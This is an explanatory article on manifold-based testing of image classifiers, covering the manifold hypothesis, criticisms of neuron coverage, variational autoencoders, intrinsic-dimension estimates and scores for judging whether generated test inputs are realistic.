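# Manifold-based testing: generating test inputs where real-world data concentrates

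## Why realistic inputs are a small part of input space

Manifold-based testing is a family of methods for finding errors in trained neural networks, most often image classifiers. The tester first learns a compact map of realistic inputs from a collection of real data. The tester then uses the map to measure how much of it a set of tests covers and to generate new tests, including some from areas the set missed. The methods grew out of software engineering research around 2020. They address the problem that nearly all possible inputs to an image classifier are meaningless, which testers of ordinary programs seldom face on this scale.

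### Testing without a specification

Engineers test an ordinary program against a written specification, and they can measure how much of its code the tests have run. In avionics, the DO-178C standard requires tests to exercise the structure of the source code to a set degree. Byun (2022) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, that this measure doesn't apply to a neural network, which lacks explicit control logic. The network also lacks a written specification, because nobody has a rule for, say, which arrangements of pixels make a handwritten 4. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* that the requirement is implicit in the training data. Developers supply some thousands of labelled examples and expect the network to extend the pattern to new ones.

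A test case for a classifier is therefore a pair, an input x and its correct label y. The tester runs the model under test on x and compares the output with y. A wrong output counts as a failure only if x is a valid input, one from the domain that the model's builders mean it to handle. Behind the failure lies a fault, which Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, locate in the training data, the model's definition or the learning framework. Suppose the training data contain hardly any sevens with a crossbar. The classifier may then misread hundreds of crossed sevens, which makes hundreds of failures and one fault. Faults are hard to pin down in a network because a learning algorithm produced its decision logic, so no faulty line of code exists to point at. (Much of the literature calls an input "fault-revealing" when, strictly, it reveals a failure.)

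### The size of the space

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, uses greyscale images 28 pixels wide and 28 high. Each of the 784 pixels has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. MNIST's training set holds 60,000 of them. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ different images were recognisable as digits, a tester choosing pixel values at random would have one chance in 10¹⁷⁸⁸ of producing one. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the number of possible images rises to around 10⁷³⁹⁸.

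Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) observe in *SINVAD* that most random greyscale images look like static. A guided search does not solve this problem. They let a simple hill-climbing search alter raw pixels until the image reached a chosen level of "surprise", a score for how far a network's internal activity departs from its activity on the training data. The resulting image had no global structure. Researchers have also built noise-like images that a classifier labels "cheetah" with high confidence. Such images are little help in predicting when a deployed classifier will go wrong, because cameras do not produce them.

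Test generators have mostly started from a real image, changed it in a way that should leave its label alone, such as adding a little noise or changing the weather over a road, and checked that the model's output stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It keeps the inputs plausible, but the tests can vary only as much as the transformations someone has thought of. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues argue that it does not supply ordinary inputs that could have come from the training data but that the model still gets wrong.

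Manifold-based testing relies on an assumption called the manifold hypothesis. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) states it in its usual form, that real-world data in a high-dimensional space concentrate near a manifold of much lower dimension. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up. The Earth's surface is one, and two numbers, latitude and longitude, fix a position on it even though the planet is three-dimensional. Images of handwritten digits are plausibly similar, because a few properties, such as the thickness and slant of the strokes, determine most of their 784 pixel values.

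If that is right, and if one can learn the surface from examples, testing becomes a much smaller problem, because a search can move through a few dozen coordinates and turn each point back into an image. The spread of a test suite over those coordinates indicates which kinds of input it has tried, and an input far from the surface probably does not belong in the suite. Whether a particular dataset has this shape must be checked empirically, and the learned surface is only an approximation. Kang and colleagues caution that a surface fitted to the training set may poorly represent valid images in general. A gap in the data that misled the classifier can leave the same gap in the learned surface, so tests generated from it may miss the resulting errors.

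### Three goals that testers confuse

Many papers on testing neural networks do not make clear which property they test for. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl distinguish three such properties. In their illustration, mistaking a mule for a donkey is a different kind of problem from mistaking a donkey for a cat because someone perturbed the image to cause that error.

*Adversarial robustness* concerns changes so small that the altered input is indistinguishable from a harmless one. A network f is robust within distance δ of an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ. Tests usually look for an x′ within that distance where f(x′) ≠ f(x).

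*Corruption robustness* concerns changes that happen in normal use, such as brightness shifts or sensor noise. It is the expected rate at which f(c(x)) = f(x), where f is the model, c comes from the real-world distribution of corruptions, and x comes from the data distribution.

*Generalization* is the expected rate at which a model's output f(x) matches the label y over the whole population of inputs the model could receive. Nobody has access to that population, so testers estimate the rate by the share of correct answers on a finite test suite.

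Both robustness formulas compare the model's outputs with each other, so a tester can check them without knowing the correct label. Generalization compares the model's output with the correct label y, and much of the difficulty of generating tests for it comes from needing a y for every new input.

Manifold-based testing checks generalization by looking for ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl treat corruption robustness as a special case of generalization because real data contain corruptions at their natural frequency. They treat adversarial robustness as separate, and compare the difference to that between functional testing and penetration testing. Byun and Rayadurgam go further and write that the presence of adversarial inputs gives no insight into performance on naturally occurring ones. The three-author paper takes the more defensible position that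 it is unknown whether adversarial robustness and generalization go together.

Testing for generalization can aim to find failures or to estimate fairly how often the model fails, and these aims conflict. A suite filled with failures overstates the failure rate, but one that matches the real population will contain few failures if the model is good. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl consider estimation the harder aim because it also requires the suite's distribution to be close to the real one.

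### Accuracy on held-out data

Developers usually test a classifier by keeping some labelled examples out of training and counting how many the model classifies correctly. They commonly keep two such sets. They use the validation set repeatedly while adjusting the model, and save the test set for choosing between finished candidates or for a final estimate of real-world performance. The inputs are real, and if they come from the population the model will be used on, the estimate is sound.

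Finding failures by collecting and labeling new images takes more work as models improve. The digit classifier that Byun and Rayadurgam tested was right on 99.15% of its validation images, so it failed on about one in 118. At that rate, a tester who wanted 1,000 failures to study would have to collect and label nearly 118,000 new images.

The estimate also holds only for data like the held-out data. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl trained three digit classifiers that scored between 98.9% and 99.4% on validation data but between 90.2% and 91.8% on test data, a drop that a developer could not have predicted from the validation scores. The test data combined EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, with a corrupted version of MNIST.

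### Neuron coverage and its critics

Software engineers first tried adapting the idea of code coverage. *DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the fraction of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of six neurons, with outputs scaled to between 0 and 1 within each layer. With a threshold of 0, four neurons are active and coverage is 0.67; with a threshold of 0.75, one is active and coverage is 0.17. A test generator can try to increase coverage by repeatedly altering images to activate more neurons.

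Variants followed quickly. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, review about a dozen, of which these come up most often:

| Criterion | What it asks of a test suite |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Push each neuron above a threshold |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Reach each of k sections of every neuron's output range |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Push neurons outside the range they showed on the training data |
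| Strong neuron activation coverage | Push neurons above the top of that range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Bring different neurons among the k most active in their layer |
| Surprise coverage | Include inputs at many distances from the training data, as judged by the network's activations |

A test suite scores higher on the boundary and strong-activation criteria when its inputs produce neuron activations outside the range seen in training, and an invalid input may do this as easily as a rare valid one.

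One objection is that the score depends on the network's design. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl compare a network that mostly uses sigmoid neurons, whose outputs are always above 0, with one that uses tanh neurons, whose outputs range from −1 to 1. With the threshold at 0, a single image gives the sigmoid network almost 100% coverage and the tanh network far less, though the two may be equally accurate. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 MNIST test images scored 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks. Developers also retrain constantly, and retraining can change a network completely, so a coverage analysis may be out of date within the day.

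The score can also be nearly the same for suites with very different contents. Byun and Rayadurgam measured it on EMNIST one digit at a time, with 28,000 images of each. Every single-digit suite scored 73.3% or 73.4%, and all ten digits together scored 73.5%. A higher threshold would probably separate suites better, but the meaning of a given threshold depends on the architecture.

The evidence that raising coverage does not help to find failures is more damaging. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper with preliminary experiments, found that adversarial examples are everywhere in the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural samples are very sparse. It concluded that earlier successes probably owed more to adversarial search than to high coverage. In a later, much larger study, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two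 standard algorithms for creating adversarial examples, added a term that pushes more neurons to fire, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and attack success, while 33 showed a negative one. For coverage and the naturalness of the images, which they scored automatically, the counts were 1 and 44. Higher coverage also tended to skew the tests towards particular output classes.

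Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, but they stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not call the metric useless. Their "defects" are successful adversarial attacks, so the study bears more directly on adversarial robustness than on generalization. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl came closer to testing generalization by selecting tests from large pools of natural and corrupted images. On digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, no criterion based purely on network structure was meaningfully better than random selection at picking out failures. On a third task, predicting a car's steering angle, the boundary and multisection criteria did beat random selection.

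In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed another fix, Neural Coverage, which drops thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues object that this measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests produce neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Simple neuron coverage does not have these problems, though it has others.

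### Where the idea came from

The proposal to search a learned space of plausible inputs instead of pixels dates from 2019 at the latest. Byun and Rayadurgam describe their test generator as a concrete form of this idea, which they credit to *SBST in the age of machine learning systems* (Yoo, 2019), a one-page contribution to a workshop on search-based software testing.

Three papers developed manifold-based testing in 2020. Two came from the University of Minnesota: *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, by Byun and Rayadurgam, and *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, which they wrote with co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University and Collins Aerospace. The third was *SINVAD*, by Kang and Yoo at KAIST in South Korea and Feldt at Chalmers in Sweden. *SINVAD* and *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* both appeared at the ICSE conference that May. All three papers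 use a variational autoencoder to learn the manifold, with one network compressing an input to a few coordinates and another rebuilding the input from them. In September 2020, Riccio (2020), a systematic mapping study of the field, still listed generating realistic inputs as an open challenge.

Byun's thesis followed in 2022, and *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) is a journal version of *SINVAD*. The idea was still current in June 2025, when it was the subject of a talk at the FSE software engineering conference, *Leveraging Latent space Generative Models for Testing* (2025). According to the talk, these models must give testers realistic data that is diverse relative to the input space of the system under test, and enough control to target a chosen region of that space.

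## How the manifold is estimated

Before generating tests, the tester has to estimate the manifold, usually by training a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the same data as the model under test. A VAE will produce a smooth map even of data that doesn't lie near a manifold, so the tester needs to check separately whether the real data does.

### What counts as a manifold

Close up, a manifold looks like ordinary d-dimensional space around every point, with the same d throughout. A line joined to a sphere is not a manifold, because the dimension changes from 1 to 2 where they meet. The letter Y is not one either, because no part of a line looks like the fork. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) gives both examples and argues that the "manifold hypothesis" has the wrong name, since having a low dimension and being a manifold are unrelated properties. The Y has dimension 1 but isn't a manifold,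 while a 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold with a very high dimension. Testers mostly need the low dimension, because it makes the search space small.

Under the hypothesis, data also need only lie *near* the surface. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) states its theorems for image patches that lie exactly on a manifold, but notes that real patches form a layer of some thickness around it. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a surface that twists enough can pass close to any finite set of points. A formal test therefore has to limit the twisting. As *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) describes, the test that Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan published in 2016 fixes the dimension, caps the volume and sets a minimum for the "reach". The reach is the distance from the surface within which every point has a single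 closest point on it, so sharp bends make it small. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) complain that the test is impossible to run in practice because the 2016 paper omits the values of key constants.

### Measured dimensions

Most empirical work measures the intrinsic dimension of a dataset instead, roughly the number of coordinates that describe it. Pick a data point x and count the other points within a distance r. If the data lie along a curve, doubling r doubles the count. On a surface it quadruples the count, and in d dimensions it multiplies the count by 2ᵈ. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give the exact version, the pointwise dimension:

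d(x) = lim (r → 0) log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

Here B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x, and μ is the probability that a data point falls inside it.

With finite data r cannot shrink to zero, so the common estimators use distances to nearest neighbours. If Tⱼ is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and the estimate uses m neighbours, then

d̂(x) = [ (1/(m−1)) · Σ log(Tₘ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to m−1.

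The estimated dimension is about 6.1 if a point's three nearest neighbours lie at distances 8, 9 and 10, and about 0.9 if they lie at distances 2, 6 and 10. Nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) averaged local estimates of intrinsic dimension over whole datasets, using 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours.

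| Dataset | Values per image | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 |

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so Pope and colleagues checked the method on generated images. They used an image generator with 128 latent coordinates, fixed all but 10 at zero, and produced pictures of one breed of dog. The estimates settled around 10, as expected.

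Different estimators can give very different intrinsic dimensions for the same data. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested eight of them on MNIST's 6,742 images of the digit 1, which researchers believe to have a dimension between 8 and 11. Five estimates fell between 7.9 and 10, but the highest was 84.66. The eight estimates ranged from 3.49 to 25.71 on 698 pictures of a sculpted face that vary only in camera position (two coordinates) and lighting (one).

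Schulte and Rügamer show that the usual nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate dimension, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises. The estimates for images are therefore better read as lower bounds. A check at dimension 10 doesn't show what the method would report for data whose true dimension is in the hundreds. A low estimate also doesn't establish that the data form a manifold, although *3L-D* (2026), which presents a set of low-light photographs, treats its own estimates as evidence that they do. For example, an estimator would return a dimension of about 1 for points along a letter Y, which isn't a manifold because of the point where its branches meet.

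Still, these numbers are far below the pixel count. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms, at about 20 dimensions by one method and 45 by another, in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The set of images that CLIP, a widely used image encoder, confidently matches to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions by the first method. Nearly all the images that such a model matches to the phrase are therefore nothing like photographs of bedrooms.

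### One surface or several

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which seems wrong for images. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, point out that the digit 8 should take more numbers to describe than the digit 1. They propose that image data lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one for each class.

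They estimated the dimension of each class separately in six image datasets. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. Estimates for a single class varied much less across random subsets of its images, so estimator noise doesn't explain the differences between classes. Classifiers also had more trouble with the higher-dimensional classes. If that holds generally, a tester should expect more failures on those classes.

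The evidence for a manifold is weaker for language models. A language model first converts each token, a word or word fragment, into a vector called its embedding. Robinson and colleagues tested whether these vectors could lie on a manifold. For each token, they counted the others within a distance r and plotted the log of the count against log r. The slope estimates the local dimension, so on a manifold it should stay constant up to the reach. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly at the 0.001 level.

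The test rejected some tokens in all four models: 68 of 50,257 in GPT2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia6.9B. Those are small fractions, but a manifold has to be regular at every point, and passing the test does not show that a token's neighbourhood is regular. The estimated local dimensions are more informative. In GPT2, at small distances, they were 20 or less for a quarter of tokens and 531 or more for another quarter.

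The weak point is the estimate of the reach, which Robinson and colleagues made by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller, a manifold might still fit, though it would be badly crumpled. The result also concerns vectors a model has learned for a fixed vocabulary, so it does not apply to photographs. But it does mean that testers of language models can't take the manifold hypothesis for granted.

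### Training a variational autoencoder

A VAE consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an image x and outputs two numbers for each of k latent coordinates, a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². Each image thus becomes a small cloud in the latent space. During training the program draws a random point z from this cloud, and the decoder turns z back into an image x̂. Both networks then adjust their weights to reduce a loss, which Byun and colleagues write, for a single image, as

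loss = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z|x) is the image's cloud, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder gives to x when it starts from z, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. The expectation E is over points z drawn from the cloud.

The first term is the reconstruction loss. If the decoder's output is a normal distribution centred on x̂ with variance γ in each pixel, this loss is ‖x − x̂‖²/(2γ) plus a part that depends only on γ and the number of pixels. It is lower when the encoder maps different images to small clouds that don't overlap, because the decoder's input then identifies which image to rebuild.

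The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero only if they are the same. Here it comes to

½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

added up over the coordinates. It pulls every cloud towards the origin and widens it towards a variance of 1. With the reconstruction cost alone, the encoder could scatter the images as isolated dots and the decoder would never learn what to draw between them. With the KL term alone, all images would share one cloud and the decoder could do no better than a single average picture. Together they push the clouds into a compact region where neighbours overlap. The decoder then has to give similar images for nearby points, which makes the latent space usable as a map. Byun and colleagues illustrate this with a VAE that has only two coordinates. Most digits form their own clusters, but the 4s and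 9s partly mix, and a point from the mixed area may decode to something that looks like both.

The value of γ sets the balance between the two terms. Take an MNIST image whose 784 pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the reconstruction is off by 0.1 at every pixel. With γ = 1, this error adds 3.9 to the loss. Encoding information in one latent coordinate, say with μᵢ = 1 and σᵢ = 0.1, adds 2.3 through the KL term, so keeping fine detail hardly lowers the total loss. With γ = 0.01, the same error adds 392. Byun and colleagues learn γ during training because too high a value makes the images blurry.

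### Adding labels and a second stage

A plain VAE generates images without labels, so a tester would have to label each one by hand. A conditional VAE takes the class label c as an extra input to both the encoder and the decoder. To make a test case, the tester chooses a label, draws a point z, and gives both to the decoder. The chosen label is the expected output. Conditioning on the label makes an image of the right class much more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Kang and colleagues, whose method SINVAD searches for images that fall between two classes, argue that a conditional VAE makes such images difficult to generate.

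A tester who draws z from the standard normal distribution may also get points on which the decoder has had little training. The KL term pulls each image's cloud towards the standard normal, but the reconstruction loss opposes this, so the combined clouds need not form a normal distribution. Some regions where the normal distribution places many points may therefore contain almost no encoded data.

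Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, addressed this by training two VAEs in sequence. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. Train a first VAE on the images in the ordinary way.
2. Encode the training images, and train a second VAE on the resulting latent vectors z. Its own latent vectors u have as many coordinates as z.
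3. To generate an image, draw u from a standard normal distribution, pass it through the second decoder to get ẑ, and pass ẑ through the first decoder to get the image.

The second VAE's task is easier because the vectors z have the same dimension as u, whereas images occupy a thin surface in a space of hundreds or thousands of pixel values. In theory the second VAE can match the distribution of z exactly, but in practice the trained network only approximates it. Byun and colleagues combined the two ideas by giving the class label to both stages. After training, they discarded the encoders, since test generation needs only the decoders.

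### Where typical points lie

About 86% of points drawn from a standard normal distribution lie within a distance of 2 from the origin when there are two latent coordinates, but only about one in two billion do when there are 32.

If the k latent coordinates are independent standard normals, the squared distance from the origin, z₁² + … + zₖ², follows a chi-squared distribution with mean k and variance 2k. Most points therefore lie in a shell around radius √k, and their distance from the origin has a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large k is. For k = 32, typical points lie near radius 5.7, and 95% are between 4.3 and 7.0. The probability density is still highest at the origin, but there is so little volume there that almost no points land near it. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, call this result the Gaussian annulus theorem and use the radii of the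 shell to decide which parts of the latent space a test suite should cover.

Typical points in the latent space lie in a shell around the centre. In 32 dimensions, the point halfway between two typical points lies, on average, at a radius of about 4, and fewer than 1% of random points are that close to the centre. A series of images that blends one digit into another along a straight line therefore passes through a sparsely populated region. The score that Byun and colleagues use to keep their search among plausible images is also highest at the origin, so it favours points closer to the centre than the shell. A decoder may still produce a good image from such a point, but the encoder does not map typical training images there.

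### Choosing the number of coordinates

Estimates of intrinsic dimension suggest a starting point for the number of latent coordinates in a VAE, which would be around 10 for MNIST. The VAE may need more because some curved surfaces can't be flattened without overlap. A sphere, for example, is two-dimensional, but any continuous map from it to a plane sends some distinct points to the same place.

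Testers have chosen the number of coordinates by trial and error. Byun and colleagues started with 64, as Dai and Wipf had suggested, and halved the number if the generated images stayed about as good. They settled on 32 for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR-10. They found it important to use the smallest number that preserved image quality, although Dai and Wipf had argued that a VAE learns to ignore unneeded coordinates. Byun and Rayadurgam used 32 coordinates to generate images of digits and 8 to measure coverage of such images, and said that the choice of 8 was arbitrary.

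When a VAE has more coordinates than it needs, the KL term can be used to identify the unused ones. If the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in a coordinate for every image, the KL divergence in that coordinate is zero and the coordinate carries no information. Dola and colleagues call these noise dimensions and find them by averaging the divergence in each coordinate over the training images. They trained a VAE with six coordinates on dSprites, an artificial dataset of simple shapes. Five coordinates corresponded to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Changing the sixth had no effect on the image, and its divergence was 0.0014, at most about a thousandth of that of any other coordinate.

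Noise dimensions also shrink the shell when testers keep only the encoder's means and discard the variances, as they often do to give each image one fixed point. In a noise dimension the mean is always near 0, so it adds almost nothing to the distance from the origin. If 20 of 32 coordinates are noise, the encoded images would lie near a radius of √12, or about 3.5, at most. A tester who expected √32, or about 5.7, would judge them all abnormal, so testers have to remove the noise dimensions before computing the radii.

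### What the estimate gets wrong

The standard score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one passes the real and the generated images through Inception V3, an existing image classifier, and records 2,048 internal features for each image. One then fits a normal distribution to each set of features, with means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, and calculates

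FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. Byun and colleagues reported two scores for each of their conditional two-stage VAEs in 2020. One is for validation images that the VAE encoded and decoded again, and the other is for new images from random points.

| Task | Latent coordinates | FID, rebuilt images | FID, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
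| MNIST | 32 | 6.64 | 8.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 32 | 17.97 | 23.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 78.06 | 91.49 |
| TaxiNet (runway images for a taxiing aircraft) | 32 | 161.32 | 157.65 |

Byun and colleagues dropped CIFAR-10 and TaxiNet from the rest of the study because the VAEs could not reliably generate realistic inputs for them. The group's early evidence for manifold-based test generation therefore comes from the two tasks with small greyscale images. The FID scores don't support fine comparisons between tasks, since they noticed that a dataset with a worse score can look more real. But the generated CIFAR-10 images were so blurry that a viewer couldn't always recognise the object.

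A second stage could not have fixed the CIFAR-10 results, because it corrects the choice of latent points, which affects only new images, and the score for rebuilt images was already 78. The more likely problem is that the manifold was too complicated for the amount of data. Pope and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that the number of examples needed to learn a manifold grows exponentially with its dimension. CIFAR-10 has about twice the estimated dimension of MNIST and fewer training images (50,000 against 60,000).

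Some blur comes from the squared-error loss. If the latent coordinates don't record exactly where a sleeve ends, the decoder minimizes its expected error by outputting the average of the possible images, which has a smeared edge. Fine texture disappears in the same way, as it did in the Fashion-MNIST and runway images. If the model under test relies on texture, its mistakes on blurred images may reflect the blur rather than a weakness it would show on real ones.

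A VAE also fills gaps that should stay empty. Brown and colleagues prove that if the latent distribution is connected (all in one piece), a continuous decoder can only produce a connected set of images. If the real data form separate clusters, the decoder must therefore generate images between them with nonzero probability. Some will be reasonable ambiguous digits, but a shape halfway between a 2 and an 8 is probably neither digit.

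To check whether real data have such gaps, Brown and colleagues compared one VAE trained on a whole dataset with a set of VAEs each trained on one class, using the same total computation. On MNIST, training by class lowered the FID from 110.7 to 81.5. Splitting the images at random raised it to 155.4, so the gain came from separating the classes, not from having more networks. These VAEs were simpler than the Minnesota group's, so only the differences between their scores are informative. Separate VAEs also did better on Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, but slightly worse on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class.

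A conditional VAE gets much of the same benefit from a single network, because its label input can switch between separate surfaces. It scored 82.0 on MNIST but hardly helped on CIFAR-10, where it scored 211.6 against the plain VAE's 213.8. This may be because a class such as "bird" itself contains several clusters.

A VAE reproduces rare kinds of image less accurately because training minimises the average loss. If 10 of MNIST's 60,000 training images show an unusual way of writing a 5, they contribute about one part in 6,000 to that average, so encoding them among the ordinary 5s and drawing ordinary 5s instead barely raises the loss. Dola and colleagues argue that VAEs are better here than generative adversarial networks, which can drop whole kinds of image. They also expect a VAE to combine features that no single training image combines. Both may be true, but a rare kind of image can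 be present on the learned manifold and still be drawn poorly, and testers most want accuracy on rare inputs.

Gaps in the training data are also hard to spot in the latent space, because the encoder computes a latent vector for any input. Even if the VAE's training data contained no crossed sevens, the encoder would place one somewhere in the space, quite possibly in the middle of the plain sevens.

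## How an input is judged to lie on or off the manifold

A VAE's encoder gives latent coordinates to any image, even random static, so a tester cannot use the encoder to judge whether an input is realistic. Dola and colleagues therefore filter out unrealistic tests before they use latent coordinates to measure coverage.

Distance in the latent space is also an unreliable filter. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) tested a score based on how far an image's latent vector lies from those of ordinary data. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random foreign image as more abnormal than a random ordinary one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With a VAE trained on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, latent distance got at least 0.88 on every foreign dataset. With one trained on CIFAR-10, it got 0.98 on random static, but only 0.28 on SVHN's house numbers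 and 0.03 on MNIST's handwritten digits, which means it nearly always rated the digits as less abnormal than real CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Scoring the whole image

The other checks score the image itself. The simplest is to encode it, decode it again and see how much has changed. Reconstruction probability, which An and Cho proposed in 2015, refines this by having the decoder output a mean mᵢ and a standard deviation sᵢ for each pixel i. The score is the density that these give to the original image:

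log p(x|z) = −Σ [ (xᵢ − mᵢ)² / (2sᵢ²) + ln sᵢ ] + constant

If the decoder predicts a standard deviation of 0.05 for a pixel, as it might in a corner that is always black, an error of 0.2 in that pixel lowers the log-likelihood by 8. The same error lowers it by only 0.125 if the predicted standard deviation is 0.4, as it might be at the edge of a pen stroke.

The check assumes that a VAE redraws unfamiliar images badly, which is often false. Xiao and colleagues found that a VAE trained on clothing redrew handwritten digits surprisingly well, and one trained on CIFAR-10 did the same with house numbers.

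PixelCNN++ is a generative model with no encoder and no latent space. It goes through the pixels in a fixed order, predicts each from the ones before it, and multiplies the results:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) · …

This gives the tester an explicit density for the whole image, whereas a VAE gives only a lower bound on it. The obvious rule is to reject any image whose density is too low.

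### Foreign images with high density

The rule can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a reversible network that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN's images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house number roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

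They found the same with clothing and digits. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST averaged 2.958 on clothing and 1.833 on MNIST. VAEs and PixelCNN, the predecessor of PixelCNN++, behaved the same way. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower density than SVHN images.

An image, like a point at the centre of the latent space, can have a high density and still be nothing like what a model would usually produce. Very plain images get the highest densities. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.85 bits per dimension on single-colour squares and 3.57 on CIFAR-10 itself, where fewer bits mean higher density. The cause is still disputed. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites some work that attributes it to errors in the models' estimates and other work that attributes it to low-level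 features shared by many datasets.

Likelihood regret, the score that Xiao and colleagues proposed, looks at how much the encoder must change to fit the image. It takes three steps:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the image under the trained VAE.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and retrain a copy of the encoder on this one image, so that the image's cloud in the latent space moves to wherever the decoder can best explain it.
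3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the first value.

If the VAE has seen many similar images, the encoder's first answer should already be close to the best one and the regret is small. An unfamiliar image leaves more room for improvement. The decoder has to stay fixed because a decoder that could also adapt would learn to draw anything; when Xiao and colleagues let it, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.875 to 0.195. These are their results for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10:

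| Foreign images | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 |
| Single colours | 0.258 | 0.974 |
| Random static | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.465 | 0.714 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.494 | 0.691 |

The score takes less than 0.3 seconds per image to compute. It performs poorly on faces and scenes, whose textures resemble those in CIFAR-10. This suggests it may work poorly for testing, where the doubtful inputs usually closely resemble the training data.

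### Setting the threshold

Any of these scores needs a cut-off. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, chose theirs with the help of a second dataset of the same image size and with no categories in common. For MNIST they used Fashion-MNIST, and for SVHN they used CIFAR-10. They scored the test images of both datasets and tried a range of thresholds. For each, let P (precision) be the share of rejected images that really are foreign, and R (recall) the share of foreign images that the threshold rejects. They kept the threshold with the highest F-measure:

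F = 2PR / (P + R)

F is low if either P or R is low. With equal numbers of both kinds of image, a threshold that rejected every image would have R = 1 but P = 0.5, so F would be only 0.67.

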